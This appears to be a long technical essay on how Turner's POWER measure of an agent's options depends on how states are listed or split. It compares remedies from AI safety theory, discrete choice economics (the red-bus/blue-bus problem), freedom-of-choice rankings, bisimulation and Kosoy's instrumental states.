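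Turner did not object to computing POWER with such a prior. But he doubted it would have the effect ofer wanted, because many simple reward functions depend on the action log, such as those that reward a particular opening.

ofer answered that few of the reward functions that rely on the log are simple. With two buttons, a function that assigns even a one-bit reward to each possible log of n presses takes about 2ⁿ bits to write down, so almost all such functions are very long.

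Although simple goals are few, they can have much of the total weight under a simplicity prior. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight. Specifying a particular sequence of n presses takes n bits, and the rest of the rule takes a fixed number of bits, c. There are 2ⁿ such goals, each with weight 2^(−n − c), so their total weight is 2^(−c), the same as that of a single goal described in c bits. (A full description must also mark where the sequence ends, which reduces the total for long sequences.) Turner was right that a simplicity prior doesn't remove goals about the log.

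Such goals need not reverse a ranking, however. In the five-state example with a log of two presses, suppose a share w of the prior is on goals that give each of the four complete logs an i.i.d. uniform reward, and the rest is on goals that give the original states i.i.d. uniform rewards regardless of the log. "Off" and "fork" are both worth 2/3 on average under the first kind of goal, but 1/2 and 2/3 under the second. By Turner's result on mixtures, the POWER of "off" is (1 − w)/2 + 2w/3, or 1/2 + w/6. The POWER of "fork" is 2/3 for any w, so its lead is (1 − w)/6, which shrinks as w grows but disappears only when every goal is about the log.

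Unlike i.i.d. rewards, a simplicity prior also distinguishes a legible log from a history recorded only in the positions of atoms. ofer acknowledged that a given sequence of actions is easier to reward when the history is easier to compute from the state. If the sequence survives only in the positions of atoms, a goal that rewards it must include a procedure for reconstructing it, which lengthens the goal's description and lowers its weight.

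The length of a goal's description depends on the language. Goals about the direction Pac-Man faces have short descriptions if the language has a single symbol for that direction, and longer ones if the description has to include how to read the direction from the screen. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a constant, since a fixed program can translate one into the other. In a small model, that constant can exceed all the differences in length between goals, in which case their ranking depends on the choice of language.

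### Measures that sum over stated goals

Some recent measures use an explicit set of goals instead of random rewards on states. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes such a measure for people who interact with an AI system. The aim is for the system to increase human power without knowing what any particular person wants.

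A goal in their theory is a set of states, and a person attains it by reaching any state in the set. In one example they give, the goals partition the terminal states, so each terminal state belongs to exactly one goal. They measure a person's power by taking the probability that the person attains each goal when pursuing it, raising each probability to an exponent ζ greater than 1, adding the results and taking the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent gives a preference for reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

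Whether splitting an outcome changes this measure depends on how the goals are redefined. In the Pac-Man model, suppose "game over" and the three survival outcomes are each a goal, and the player makes no mistakes. "Alive" then has log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and "caught" has 0. If the modeller splits "game over" into several versions but keeps them all in the same goal, "caught" stays at 0 bits, because the player still reaches that goal with certainty whether the player or chance selects the version. Keeping the versions in one goal corresponds to carrying over the original outcome's reward to each version.

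If each version is a separate goal, a free choice among four versions raises "caught" to 2 bits, above "alive". If chance picks the version, the player attains each of the four goals with probability 1/4. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and "caught" falls to −2 bits. The POWER of "caught" stays at 1/2 under the same chance split. Heitzig and Potham decided against using single states as goals partly for this kind of reason, remarking in a footnote that the resulting set of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements".

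The logarithm removes one problem with even splits. If every terminal state is split into m versions that the player can choose among, and each version is its own goal, then "alive" has log₂(3m) bits and "caught" has log₂ m bits. The difference is log₂ 3 for every m, whereas the POWER lead could shrink or grow depending on the reward distribution.

A year later, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived a similar formula from axioms. One axiom requires that a person's power over two parts of the world that don't interact equal the sum of her power over each part, if the goals are simple combinations of a goal for each part. Being free to write any one of k blog entries, in addition to everything else she can do, therefore adds log₂ k bits to her power in every situation, which again leaves the differences between situations unchanged.

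One proof in the 2026 paper also assumes that goals ignore an added distinction. The robot can commit in advance to behaving a certain way, and the model treats states with different commitment histories as different. To show that such commitments help people, Heitzig and Potham assume that people's goals don't depend on whether the robot has made one. They pair each state of the game without a commitment with a state of the game with it, and each goal contains either both states or neither. If the person and the robot behave equivalently in both games, the person attains every goal equally well. A commitment can then change a person's power only by changing what people expect and do.

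The measure accounts for people not always picking the best option. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses among k actions, each leading to a different goal, and picks the right action e^β times as often as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, power is greatest when k is about e^β − 1. Beyond that point, adding options lowers power because the added mistakes outweigh the benefit of more choice.

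This limits how much splitting "game over" can raise power. If a player picks the right action 20 times as often as any given wrong one, then with k options he attains each goal with probability 20/(19 + k), so his power is log₂(400k/(19 + k)²). Three survival outcomes give 1.310 bits. "Caught" gives more than that when split into 4 versions, peaks at 19, and gives less from 121 onwards. An ideal player would keep gaining power with every new version.

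According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, the set of goals can distort the measure, for example when some goals come in many more variations than others. A possible remedy discussed there is to make each state a goal, so that no one has to choose the goals separately. But the measure then depends on the list of states again. Under the appendix's proposed formula, with a perfectly rational player and hardly any discounting, "caught" with k versions to choose from has log₂(1 + k) bits and "alive" has log₂(1 + 3). "Caught" overtakes "alive" at k = 4, the same point as under i.i.d. rewards.

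### Symmetry between outcomes

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees that end in a finite set of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and each final outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. Unlike Turner's agents, it receives no rewards before the final outcome.

To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random from a symmetric distribution, so any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. He also requires the distribution to be regular, meaning that every region of positive volume in the space of possible utility functions has positive probability. Under these two conditions, the utilities of different outcomes need not be drawn independently.

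Splitting an outcome matters here because both conditions apply to the outcomes as listed. Suppose again that dying offers four versions of "game over" and survival offers three other outcomes. Under any symmetric distribution, the best of four outcomes is worth at least as much on average as the best of three, and regularity makes it worth strictly more, so dying ranks higher.

Carried-over utilities would prevent this, but they violate both symmetry and regularity. If two versions of "game over" always have equal utility, swapping one of them with a survival outcome produces assignments that the original distribution rules out, so the distribution isn't symmetric. It isn't regular either, because the assignments in which two outcomes have equal utility have zero volume. Giving the versions similar but not always equal utilities can satisfy regularity, but it still breaks symmetry if the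 versions resemble each other more than they resemble the survival outcomes.

A symmetric distribution can make all pairs of outcomes equally similar, but this doesn't help, because it lowers the value of every choice in the same proportion. If the rewards of the seven outcomes are Gaussian and every pair has correlation r, dying is worth 1.029 × √(1 − r) and surviving is worth 0.846 × √(1 − r).

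Tarsney motivates symmetry by saying that if we are ignorant, we should not favor any outcome over another in advance. That is reasonable once we have a list of outcomes that deserve equal treatment. But someone who counts the four versions as one outcome is equally impartial about a shorter list, and the two lists lead to different conclusions about whether to die.

### Deciding which distinctions matter

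Each remedy therefore requires a judgement about which differences between states are likely to matter for a goal. Carried-over rewards depend on this judgement through the choice of the original list of states, feature-based rewards through the choice of features and weights, a simplicity prior through the choice of language, and stated goals through the choice of which sets of states count as attaining them.

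Carrying over rewards can also preserve a bad judgement. Adam's three-state Pac-Man gives survival no advantage over dying. If a later modeller splits survival into three outcomes but carries over the rewards, all three outcomes have the same reward and survival stays at 1/2. This follows from the invariance result, under which the new model keeps the first model's values, whatever they were.

When a measure guides decisions, a poor choice can affect how a system treats people. When Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people, they give less weight to gains for people who already have more power. Suppose two people can each attain either of two goals with certainty, but the modeller has listed each of the second person's goals in eight variations that she can choose among. The first person then has 1 bit of power and the second has 4. At an inequality-aversion setting of 1, a small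 gain for the first person counts eight times as much as the same gain for the second, although their real situations are alike.

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the set of possible goals from what large language models have learned about the world and about human goals in general. They also call for independent attempts to break their approach, which they say could go wrong in places such as the world model's level of detail and the choice of potential goals.

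## Duplicate options in economics: the red bus and the blue bus

Economists who forecast how people travel or where they will live also average the best of several random values, and they have argued about duplicate options since 1960. In their field, discrete choice theory, each option has a utility, a number that measures how much a person wants it, and the person picks the option with the highest one. The analyst can observe only some of what determines the utilities and treats the rest as random.

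*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) describes two equivalent interpretations of this randomness. One person may draw new tastes before each choice, or the analyst may draw people at random from a population whose tastes are fixed but differ from person to person. POWER fits the second interpretation, with reward functions in place of people.

Transport economists also measure a person's situation by the average utility of their best option. In *Disaggregate Travel and Mobility Choice Models and Measures of Accessibility*, Ben-Akiva and Lerman define accessibility as the expected maximum utility that a consumer gets from a situation. In *Passenger travel demand forecasting*, Ben-Akiva measures the benefit of a change in transport services by how much the change raises this expectation. If an agent can move in one step to any of several terminal states, its POWER is the same expectation,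 with the states' rewards as the utilities.

### Gumbel utilities and the log-sum

In the logit model, the most common model in the field, the utility of option j is Vⱼ, which the analyst can calculate from what she observes, plus a random part. The random parts are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, under which a draw is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Its mean is about 0.577 (Euler's constant) and its standard deviation is π/√6, or about 1.283.

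This distribution makes the expected maximum easy to find. Option j's utility is at most x with probability exp(−e^(Vⱼ − x)). The best utility is at most x only if all of them are, so we multiply these probabilities, which adds the exponents:

exp(−e^(−x) × Σ e^(Vⱼ)) = exp(−e^(I − x)), where I = ln Σ e^(Vⱼ).

The best utility therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by I, and its average is I + 0.577. Transport economists call I the log-sum. Ben-Akiva leaves out the 0.577, as do the values below, because it makes no difference when comparing two situations. Kenneth Train explains in his textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* that nobody can measure the absolute level of utility.

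For n options with V = 0, the log-sum is ln n, so doubling the number of options always adds ln 2, or about 0.693. On the standardised scale used earlier for other distributions, a hundred options are worth 3.59 standard deviations more than one, which is between the Gaussian and exponential figures.

### A second bus

Suppose a traveller can go by car or by blue bus, and V is 0 for both. The log-sum is ln 2, or 0.693. The bus company then paints half its buses red, and the analyst lists red and blue buses as separate options. The log-sum rises to ln 3, or 1.099, although the timetable and fares have not changed and the traveller has gained nothing. With k colours it would be ln(1 + k), because k copies of an option add ln k to that option's value.

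The logit model also predicts the wrong choices. It sets the probability of choosing an option to that option's e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all options, so the car's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the second bus is added. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed a rule of this form in 1959, in which every option has a positive value and people choose it with a probability proportional to that value. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options never depend on what else is available.

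Gerard Debreu objected to this in his 1960 review of Luce's book, with an example about three records. One was of a Debussy quartet, and the other two were of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener picks Debussy three times out of five against either Beethoven record alone. Luce's rule then gives the three records values in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so the listener picks Debussy from all three only 3/7 of the time. A listener who usually picks Debussy over Beethoven would now usually pick Beethoven, just because a second conductor had recorded the symphony. *Debreu's choice model*, a later article in the journal *Theory and Decision*, notes that this criticism became known as the red-bus blue-bus example.

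In McFadden's version, the options are a pony and two bicycles of different colours. If people split evenly between the pony and one bicycle, we would expect half of them still to choose the pony after the second bicycle is added, and a quarter to choose each bicycle. A model whose random parts are i.i.d. and continuous cannot produce this result, whatever the shape of their distribution, because three options with equal values of V are each the best with probability 1/3. McFadden concludes that a model must account for how similar the options are.

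The Gumbel distribution does handle one kind of duplication well. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, imagines offering someone a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should not depend on k. Yellott proves that, among models with i.i.d. random parts, only the Gumbel distribution guarantees this.

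This is because the best of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by ln k, with the same spread. Under a Gaussian distribution, the best of k draws varies less as k grows, so if coffee has a higher V than the other drinks, it is chosen more and more often.

For the same reason, splitting every terminal state equally can't reverse a ranking under Gumbel rewards if the agent chooses among the versions. The earlier state A offers a choice of three terminal states, while in state B a coin toss decides between a single terminal state and a choice of twenty. In the limit of discount rate 1, A is worth ln 3, or 1.099, and B is worth half of ln 20, or 1.498. Splitting every terminal state into m versions adds ln m to both, so B stays 0.399 ahead. But painting the buses splits only one of the traveller's two options, and an uneven split like that can reverse a ranking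 even under Gumbel rewards.

### The nested logit model

Economists deal with the second bus by using the nested logit model, which puts both buses in a group whose members share part of their random utility. Each bus has a random utility of S + L × G, where S is the same for both buses and G is a separate Gumbel draw for each. The parameter L, between 0 and 1, measures how much the buses differ. The modeller chooses the distribution of S so that the total is a standard Gumbel variable, which is possible for every L.

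A traveller who takes a bus gets S either way and picks the bus with the larger G. The larger of two Gumbel draws is distributed like one draw plus ln 2, so the better bus is worth as much as a single bus plus L ln 2. The choice between the car and the group of buses therefore has the log-sum

ln(e⁰ + e^(L ln 2)) = ln(1 + 2^L).

With k colours, the 2 in this formula becomes k.

| L | Log-sum, two colours | Probability of car, two colours | Log-sum, 100 colours | Probability of car, 100 colours |
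|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.099 | 0.333 | 4.615 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.414 | 2.398 | 0.091 |
| 0.25 | 0.784 | 0.457 | 1.426 | 0.240 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden derives these choice probabilities from a broader family of models. He proves that a nested logit model is consistent with people maximising their utility if the parameter for each group lies between 0 and 1.

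For two options, the correlation between their random utilities is 1 − L², because the separate part, L × G, accounts for a share L² of the variance. At L = 0.5, for example, the correlation is 0.75. He writes that the correlation is 1 − L, which appears to be a slip.

In the Pac-Man model, k versions of "game over" are worth L ln k and three independent survival outcomes are worth ln 3, so dying ranks higher once k exceeds 3^(1/L). At a correlation of 0.9, L is 0.316 and 33 versions are enough, compared with about 160 under Gaussian rewards. At 0.99, L is 0.1 and it takes 59,050 versions, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁶ under Gaussian rewards. Far fewer versions are needed at the same correlation because the Gumbel distribution has a heavier upper tail than the Gaussian.

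As under Gaussian rewards, enough versions can still outweigh any fixed degree of similarity. But McFadden notes that groups can contain smaller groups to any depth, and each level can have its own parameter, so L can fall as the distinctions become more trivial. If the modeller divides the buses by colour with L = 1/2, divides each colour into two shades with L = 1/4, and keeps halving L at each further level, all the distinctions together add at most ln 2, as much as one genuinely separate bus.

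### Many homes in one neighbourhood

The number of options, a nuisance so far, is often informative in models of where people go or live. A shopper choosing between two districts has more reason to visit the one with four hundred shops than the one with four. Analysts usually work with whole districts because listing every shop or home would take too long, and they add a size term to account for how many each district contains.

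The size term has the same form as the value of the extra buses. If a district contains N homes with the same V, its value is V + L ln N. If the homes' random utilities are independent, L is 1. At the other extreme, where people see no difference between the homes, L is 0 and a large district is no more attractive than a small one.

Steven Lerman estimated this coefficient from data on where people live in Washington, D.C., using census tracts as districts. McFadden reports an estimate of 0.492 with a standard error of 0.094. This is more than five standard errors from both 0 and 1, so the homes in a tract were somewhere between duplicates and fully separate options. If two tracts are otherwise alike and one has ten times as many homes, the odds of choosing it are 10^0.492, or about 3.1 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 if L were 1.

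John Quigley's model of housing demand in Pittsburgh used the extreme case where L is 0. In that case, the value of each type of housing depends only on its best dwelling, however many dwellings it includes. McFadden shows that variety also matters when L is above 0. If two tracts have the same number of homes and the same average V, the one whose homes differ more has the higher value.

The red-bus problem could still arise here if homes were counted from a land registry that listed every home in one tract twice. That tract's odds would rise by 41 per cent (a factor of 2^0.492), although no homes had been added. Lerman's coefficient applies to homes, and applying it to registry entries would give a different and worse model. Similarly, any estimate of L for the states of an MDP would hold only for the kind of distinction between states used to estimate it.

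### Estimating L when the goals are hypothetical

Economists can estimate L from people's choices. Suppose half of all travellers drive when there is one bus colour, and the share falls to P when the company adds a second. In the two-bus model, (1 − P)/P = 2^L, so L = log₂((1 − P)/P). If 40 per cent still drive, L is 0.585. If the share stays at half, L is 0 and the buses are duplicates.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, argue that duplicates can be identified only from behaviour. Two buses may differ physically only in colour, but they are different options to a traveller who cares about colour. They call two sets of options duplicates if replacing one set with the other never changes how often people choose any other option.

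They also show that sorting options into separate groups can be too simple, because two options together can duplicate a third that neither duplicates alone. In their example, a large airline flies to two destinations, and two small airlines each fly to a different one of them. A traveller picks a destination by tossing a fair coin, then picks at random among the airlines that fly there. She chooses the large airline with probability 3/4 when it competes with either small one. When it competes with both, the probability is 1/2, but Luce's rule predicts 3/5.

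Gul and colleagues model such choices using attributes. The decision maker first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks an option that has it. Options that share attributes compete with each other more than with the rest. In their bus example, being a bus has value 3 and being a train has value 2, so people take the train 40 per cent of the time, whether there is one bus or three.

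Average achievable value has no such record of choices, because it averages over goals that are mostly ones nobody has ever had. To find out what an agent could achieve under the goals people are likely to give it, we could collect reward functions that engineers have written for similar agents. Suppose that, in a Pac-Man model with one survival outcome and one ending, dying is optimal under half of the collected functions. If adding a second ending raises this to 55 per cent, the formula gives L = log₂(0.55/0.45), or 0.29. It would be simpler to compare the rewards that each function gives to the two endings.

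Such a sample is limited by what engineers have seen. Engineers who have never seen a game-over screen that shows which way Pac-Man was facing will not have written rewards for it, but that is only weak evidence that nobody will ever care. A similar problem arises with a person's own options, although we can at least watch what people choose or ask them.

If the measure is meant to be neutral between all conceivable goals, no sample could be representative, so L would depend on the modeller's judgement, as the earlier remedies do. The economists' method is most helpful to those who already accept that the measure should reflect likely goals.

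### Ranking menus by how much freedom they offer

Another group of economists has asked how much freedom of choice a menu of options gives a person. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu derived a simple answer from three conditions:

- All menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
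- Adding the same new option to two menus never changes how they compare.

Together, these conditions imply that a menu offers more freedom exactly when it has more options. Any two single-option menus, {x} and {y}, offer equal freedom, and adding the same new options to both, one at a time, keeps them equal. Replacing one option in a menu with another therefore never changes how much freedom the menu offers. Repeated replacements can turn any menu into any other of the same size, so menus of equal size offer equal freedom. The menu {x, y} offers more freedom than {x}, and this remains true as we add the same new options to both, so adding an option to a menu always increases freedom.

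The argument fails because its third condition does not allow for a new option that duplicates something on one menu but not on the other. A menu with only the car and a menu with only the blue bus offer equal freedom. Under the third condition, adding the red bus to both must keep them equal, so a choice between car and bus would offer no more freedom than a choice between two colours of bus. Few people would accept this. Amartya Sen had a different objection to counting, which was that three terrible options score as high as three excellent ones.

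Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) measures the diversity of a menu by the attributes of its options instead of the number of options. Each attribute has a weight, and the menu's diversity is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. A second bus adds only the weight of any attributes it has that the first one lacks.

This sum is also the average achievable value when each goal gives a reward of 1 to options with a certain attribute and 0 to all others, and the goal's probability is the attribute's weight. The best reward on a menu is then 1 if some option has the attribute and 0 otherwise, so the expected best reward is the menu's diversity. For example, if the goal is "a car" with probability 0.4, "any bus" with probability 0.5 and "a red bus" with probability 0.1, the menu of car and blue bus has a diversity of 0.9, while the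 menu of two buses has a diversity of 0.6. Adding the red bus to the first menu raises its diversity by only 0.1.

David Kreps took another approach in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considered someone who picks a menu now and an option from it later, and who doesn't yet know what her tastes will be then. He assumed that she never prefers a menu to a larger one containing it, and that if adding some options to a menu doesn't benefit her, adding them to any menu that contains the first doesn't either. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes, found the best option on the menu for each, and added up the utilities.

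In *A Note on Freedom and Flexibility* (1995), Kenneth Arrow proposed measuring the freedom a menu offers by the expected utility of its best option, averaged over the preferences the person might turn out to have. This measure has the same form as average optimal value for a one-step choice. The second bus adds nothing if the traveller is sure never to care about colour, and adds a little if she might.

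Kreps's approach also suggests using choices between menus as evidence. If a traveller would pay nothing for the right to choose the colour of her bus, we learn before she takes one that she expects never to care about the colour. But we can't tell from these choices exactly which tastes she considers possible, because different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus.

Pattanaik and Xu's count can be written as a sum of this kind too. Suppose the list has one taste for each option, which gives that option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The sum of the best utilities then equals the number of options on the menu. Ranking menus by counting options therefore treats red buses and blue buses as if they could never satisfy the same traveller.

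## Merging states that no observation can tell apart

An economist who suspects that two buses are duplicates can keep both as options and treat their utilities as correlated. A modeller could instead remove the duplicate before drawing any rewards. This requires a rule for deciding when two states are the same. Computer scientists use a standard one, called bisimulation, to shrink models that are too large to solve.

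### Same rewards, same moves

Bisimulation sorts the states of an MDP into groups. Two states can share a group only if they give the same rewards and, for each action, have the same total probability of moving to each group. Two states can meet the second condition without sharing any successors, because it compares only the probabilities of reaching groups. The modeller then merges each group into one state. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credit the definition to Givan, Dean and Greig (2003).

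The condition on the actions is the one that carried-over rewards needed, and the same induction shows that merging leaves every optimal value unchanged.

Some rules merge more states than bisimulation does. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, lists five rules from their earlier paper, *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). The rules range from bisimulation, which preserves the most detail, to one that preserves only which action is best. Solving the merged model gives an optimal policy for the original model under the first four rules, but can give a worse one under the last.

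The paper illustrates the rules with a grid in which each state records a colour, a counter and two coordinates. One action raises the counter for a fixed penalty, and the counter affects nothing else. A rule that preserves the optimal value of every action merges states that differ only in the counter. Bisimulation would merge them too, because they give the same rewards and lead to the same groups.

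The counter is much like the unread blog. Bisimulation can drop the counter, but only because the rewards already don't depend on it.

### Merging before or after the draw

When a measure averages over rewards, we can draw a reward function first and then merge duplicate states. If rewards are i.i.d. across states and continuous, two states have the same reward with probability 0, so no states merge. All-or-nothing rewards produce some duplicates, but merging them preserves every optimal value and therefore leaves POWER unchanged.

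To merge first, we have to drop the condition on rewards. If the same actions are available in every state, we can then put all the states in one group, since every action leads from that group back to itself with probability 1. The model collapses to one state whose POWER is the mean reward, so the prisoner and the rich person have the same POWER.

Something other than rewards must therefore separate the states initially. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any initial grouping of the states and splits groups only as far as the actions require. We can create the initial grouping by labelling each state with what the agent observes there.

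In the five-state example, suppose the agent observes only whether it is switched on. The initial groups are "off" on its own and the other four states together. Button 1 leads from "start" to "off", but it keeps the agent on from "fork", "left" and "right", so "start" is split into its own group. From each of the remaining three states, both buttons lead back to one of those three, so the splitting stops. "Fork" is therefore merged with the two rooms it leads to and loses its advantage over "off".

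Now suppose that "left" looks blue and "right" looks red, while "start" and "fork" both look grey. Button 1 leads to different places from the two grey states, so the algorithm separates them, and all five states survive. With i.i.d. uniform rewards for the merged states, the results are:

| What the agent observes | Merged states | POWER of "off" | POWER of "fork" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
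| Whether it is on | 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Whether it is on, and the colour of the room | 5 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

(If a switched-off agent had one button and every other state had two, the number of buttons would serve as a label, with the same result as the second row.)

The labels now determine which states count as distinct, as the list of states did before. Turner would take the labels from the agent's encoding, but he already treats each observation as a separate state, so there is nothing left to merge. Castro and colleagues describe the same effect. If a state's identity counts as an observation, two separate but identical parts of a model remain distinct merely because their states have different numbers.

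A reader raised this kind of merging in the comments on Turner's Pac-Man essay, assuming that a good grouping of states should be "model-irrelevant". *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives "model-irrelevance abstraction" as another name for bisimulation. Turner asked why anyone would need such a condition once the agent's sensors and actions are given. The reader suspected that the theory would have problems whenever rewards are decoupled from the agent's sensors. Turner didn't understand the objection and asked for a concrete example, but the two never worked out what they disagreed about.

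### Rewards for what an experiment could reveal

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of a reward that the agent's sensors can't detect. The paper uses partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent's observations need not reveal the whole state.

Her example has a starting state with reward 1/2, a bad state with reward 0 and a good state with reward 1. One of the two actions always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Since it receives the same observation whatever happens, it can never find out. If both possibilities are equally likely, it can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that knew the right action would collect 1 at every step after the first. At a discount rate of 0.9, the expected total is 5 for the first agent and 9.5 for the second.

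Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whether or not it exists. She contrasts it with Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but somebody could go and check.

Choices of the first kind count fully toward POWER. If the three states have i.i.d. uniform rewards, each has a POWER of 2/3, because an optimal agent picks the better of two states at every step. Merging states that look and behave alike leaves one state, with a POWER of 1/2.

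Kosoy's solution is to assign rewards to what she calls instrumental states, which she defines by their observable consequences. She builds them one step at a time. With no steps left, there is only one instrumental state, because there is nothing left to observe. A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation under each action. With two actions and two observations, it is a point in a square whose axes are the probabilities of the first observation under each action. A two-step instrumental state adds a one-step instrumental state for each action and each observation that could follow it, and so on indefinitely.

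An instrumental state is a complete account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. If two instrumental states differ, some policy produces different observation probabilities in them, so repeated experiments could tell them apart. Every state in every POMDP with the same actions and observations corresponds to exactly one instrumental state. A reward function on instrumental states therefore assigns rewards in all these POMDPs, however each modeller has listed the states.

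Kosoy published this in April 2019, eight months before the first version of the paper that defined POWER. She wanted to limit how much an agent loses while it learns to pursue a reward that it doesn't perceive directly. She did not propose instrumental states to fix POWER.

### Mixtures

Kosoy also requires that if one instrumental state is a probabilistic mixture of two others, its reward must be the same mixture of their rewards. This requirement rules out i.i.d. rewards in some models.

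Suppose a coin in one closed box already lies heads up or tails up, with equal probability, while in a second closed box a machine will toss a fair coin when someone lifts the lid. Nobody can tell by experiment which box is which. Yet bisimulation distinguishes three states inside the closed boxes: heads, tails and not yet tossed. They differ because lifting the lid reveals heads for certain in the first state, tails for certain in the second, and either with equal probability in the third. Castro and colleagues construct a similar pair of states, which produce the same sequences of rewards with the same probabilities but are not bisimilar.

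Suppose an agent must choose one of the boxes and its discount rate is close to 0, so that only the reward of the closed box matters. With i.i.d. uniform rewards for the three states, the first box is worth the average of two draws and the second is worth one draw. By the formula for a chance split with k = 2, the better box is worth 5/8 + 1/48, or 0.646, on average. Under Kosoy's requirement, the reward for "not yet tossed" must be the average of the rewards for heads and tails. Both boxes are then worth the same under every reward function, so with a mean reward of 1/2, the better box is worth only 1/2 on average.

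Her reason is that a rational agent values a lottery at the expected value of its outcomes. If no experiment can distinguish a state from a lottery, giving the state a different value again makes the reward depend on something unobservable.

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) shows that, for any finite number of turns, every POMDP has a deterministic equivalent that no observations and actions could distinguish from it. For example, a game with twenty coin tosses can become one in which every toss was decided beforehand, with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible hidden starting states. If each of these states had a separate reward, average achievable value would depend on which of the two indistinguishable descriptions the modeller chose.

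Kosoy also proves that for every reward function she allows, there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward. The estimate is for the state in which the experiment began, because the experiment may destroy what it measures. She imagines a machine making paperclips inside a shuttered box. Opening the shutter shows the metal's shape but also sets off the manipulators inside, which ruin it.

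### Undetectable and irrelevant differences

Versions of "game over" that differ only in name merge into one instrumental state, because the same screen appears whatever the player does. "Caught" then has a POWER of 1/2. If the screen shows which way Pac-Man was facing, the versions remain separate, and with i.i.d. rewards a free choice among four of them is still worth 4/5.

The blog also still counts, provided that the student could open the page and look. It doesn't matter that no one ever reads it, because the definition covers every possible policy, including ones that nobody follows. The same test applies to the two-press log in the five-state example. If no action can ever reveal the log, its entries merge and it has no effect on POWER. But if a display shows the log even after shutdown, the entries stay separate and "off" still has the same POWER as "fork". A robot in a sealed box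 can see where its arms are, so its many arm positions still count.

Merging removes differences that the agent cannot detect, but differences in the blog are detectable and only irrelevant. The agent's sensors and actions determine which differences it can detect. No experiment on the environment can show which differences are irrelevant, because that depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

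Kosoy has a related reason for keeping the agent's history out of the reward. Like goals that depend on an action log, rewards that depend on everything the agent has observed so far can make any given policy optimal, so they can't distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour without further assumptions. But if the agent can consult a log of its history, that log is part of the environment, so the reward can still depend on the history through what the agent can observe.

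### How far apart two states are

Exact merging is also sensitive to tiny differences between states. Suppose the player can choose between two game-over screens that are identical except that one flickers with a probability of 0.001 at each time step. An observer who watched long enough would eventually tell them apart, so they count as two instrumental states. Under i.i.d. uniform rewards, the POWER of "caught" rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

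Kosoy defines a distance that can soften the jump. For the first n steps, the distance between two states is the largest difference in reward that any permitted reward function with values between 0 and 1 could give them. She multiplies this by λⁿ, for some λ between 0 and 1, and takes the largest result over all n, so differences that take longer to appear count for less. She uses the distance to identify rewards that an agent can estimate in a bounded expected time, but it would also allow rewards that vary smoothly from state to state.

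For the two screens, the n-step distance is the probability of at least one flicker, 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With λ = 0.9, the distance between the screens is the largest value of 0.9ⁿ × (1 − 0.999ⁿ), which is about 0.0035, at n = 9. If the rewards of two states can differ by at most their distance, and each screen's reward averages 1/2, the second screen adds at most half that distance, or about 0.0017, to the POWER of "caught". Under i.i.d. rewards, it adds 0.167.

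This doesn't help with the blog. If the student can open the page at the next step, two blogs that differ by one letter are at distance 0.9, the maximum possible. If reaching the page took twenty steps, the distance would fall to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The distance measures how quickly and reliably an agent could notice a difference, which is a poor guide to how much anyone would care about it.

### Differences the agent won't live to see

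Some differences matter a great deal even though the agent can never observe them. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. If death means receiving one special observation forever, all deaths are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, so the robot can't have a goal that treats dying to save the person differently from dying for nothing. With uniform rewards, a doomed robot that can still choose between these two endings has a POWER of 1/2, instead of the 2/3 one would expect from a choice between two outcomes.

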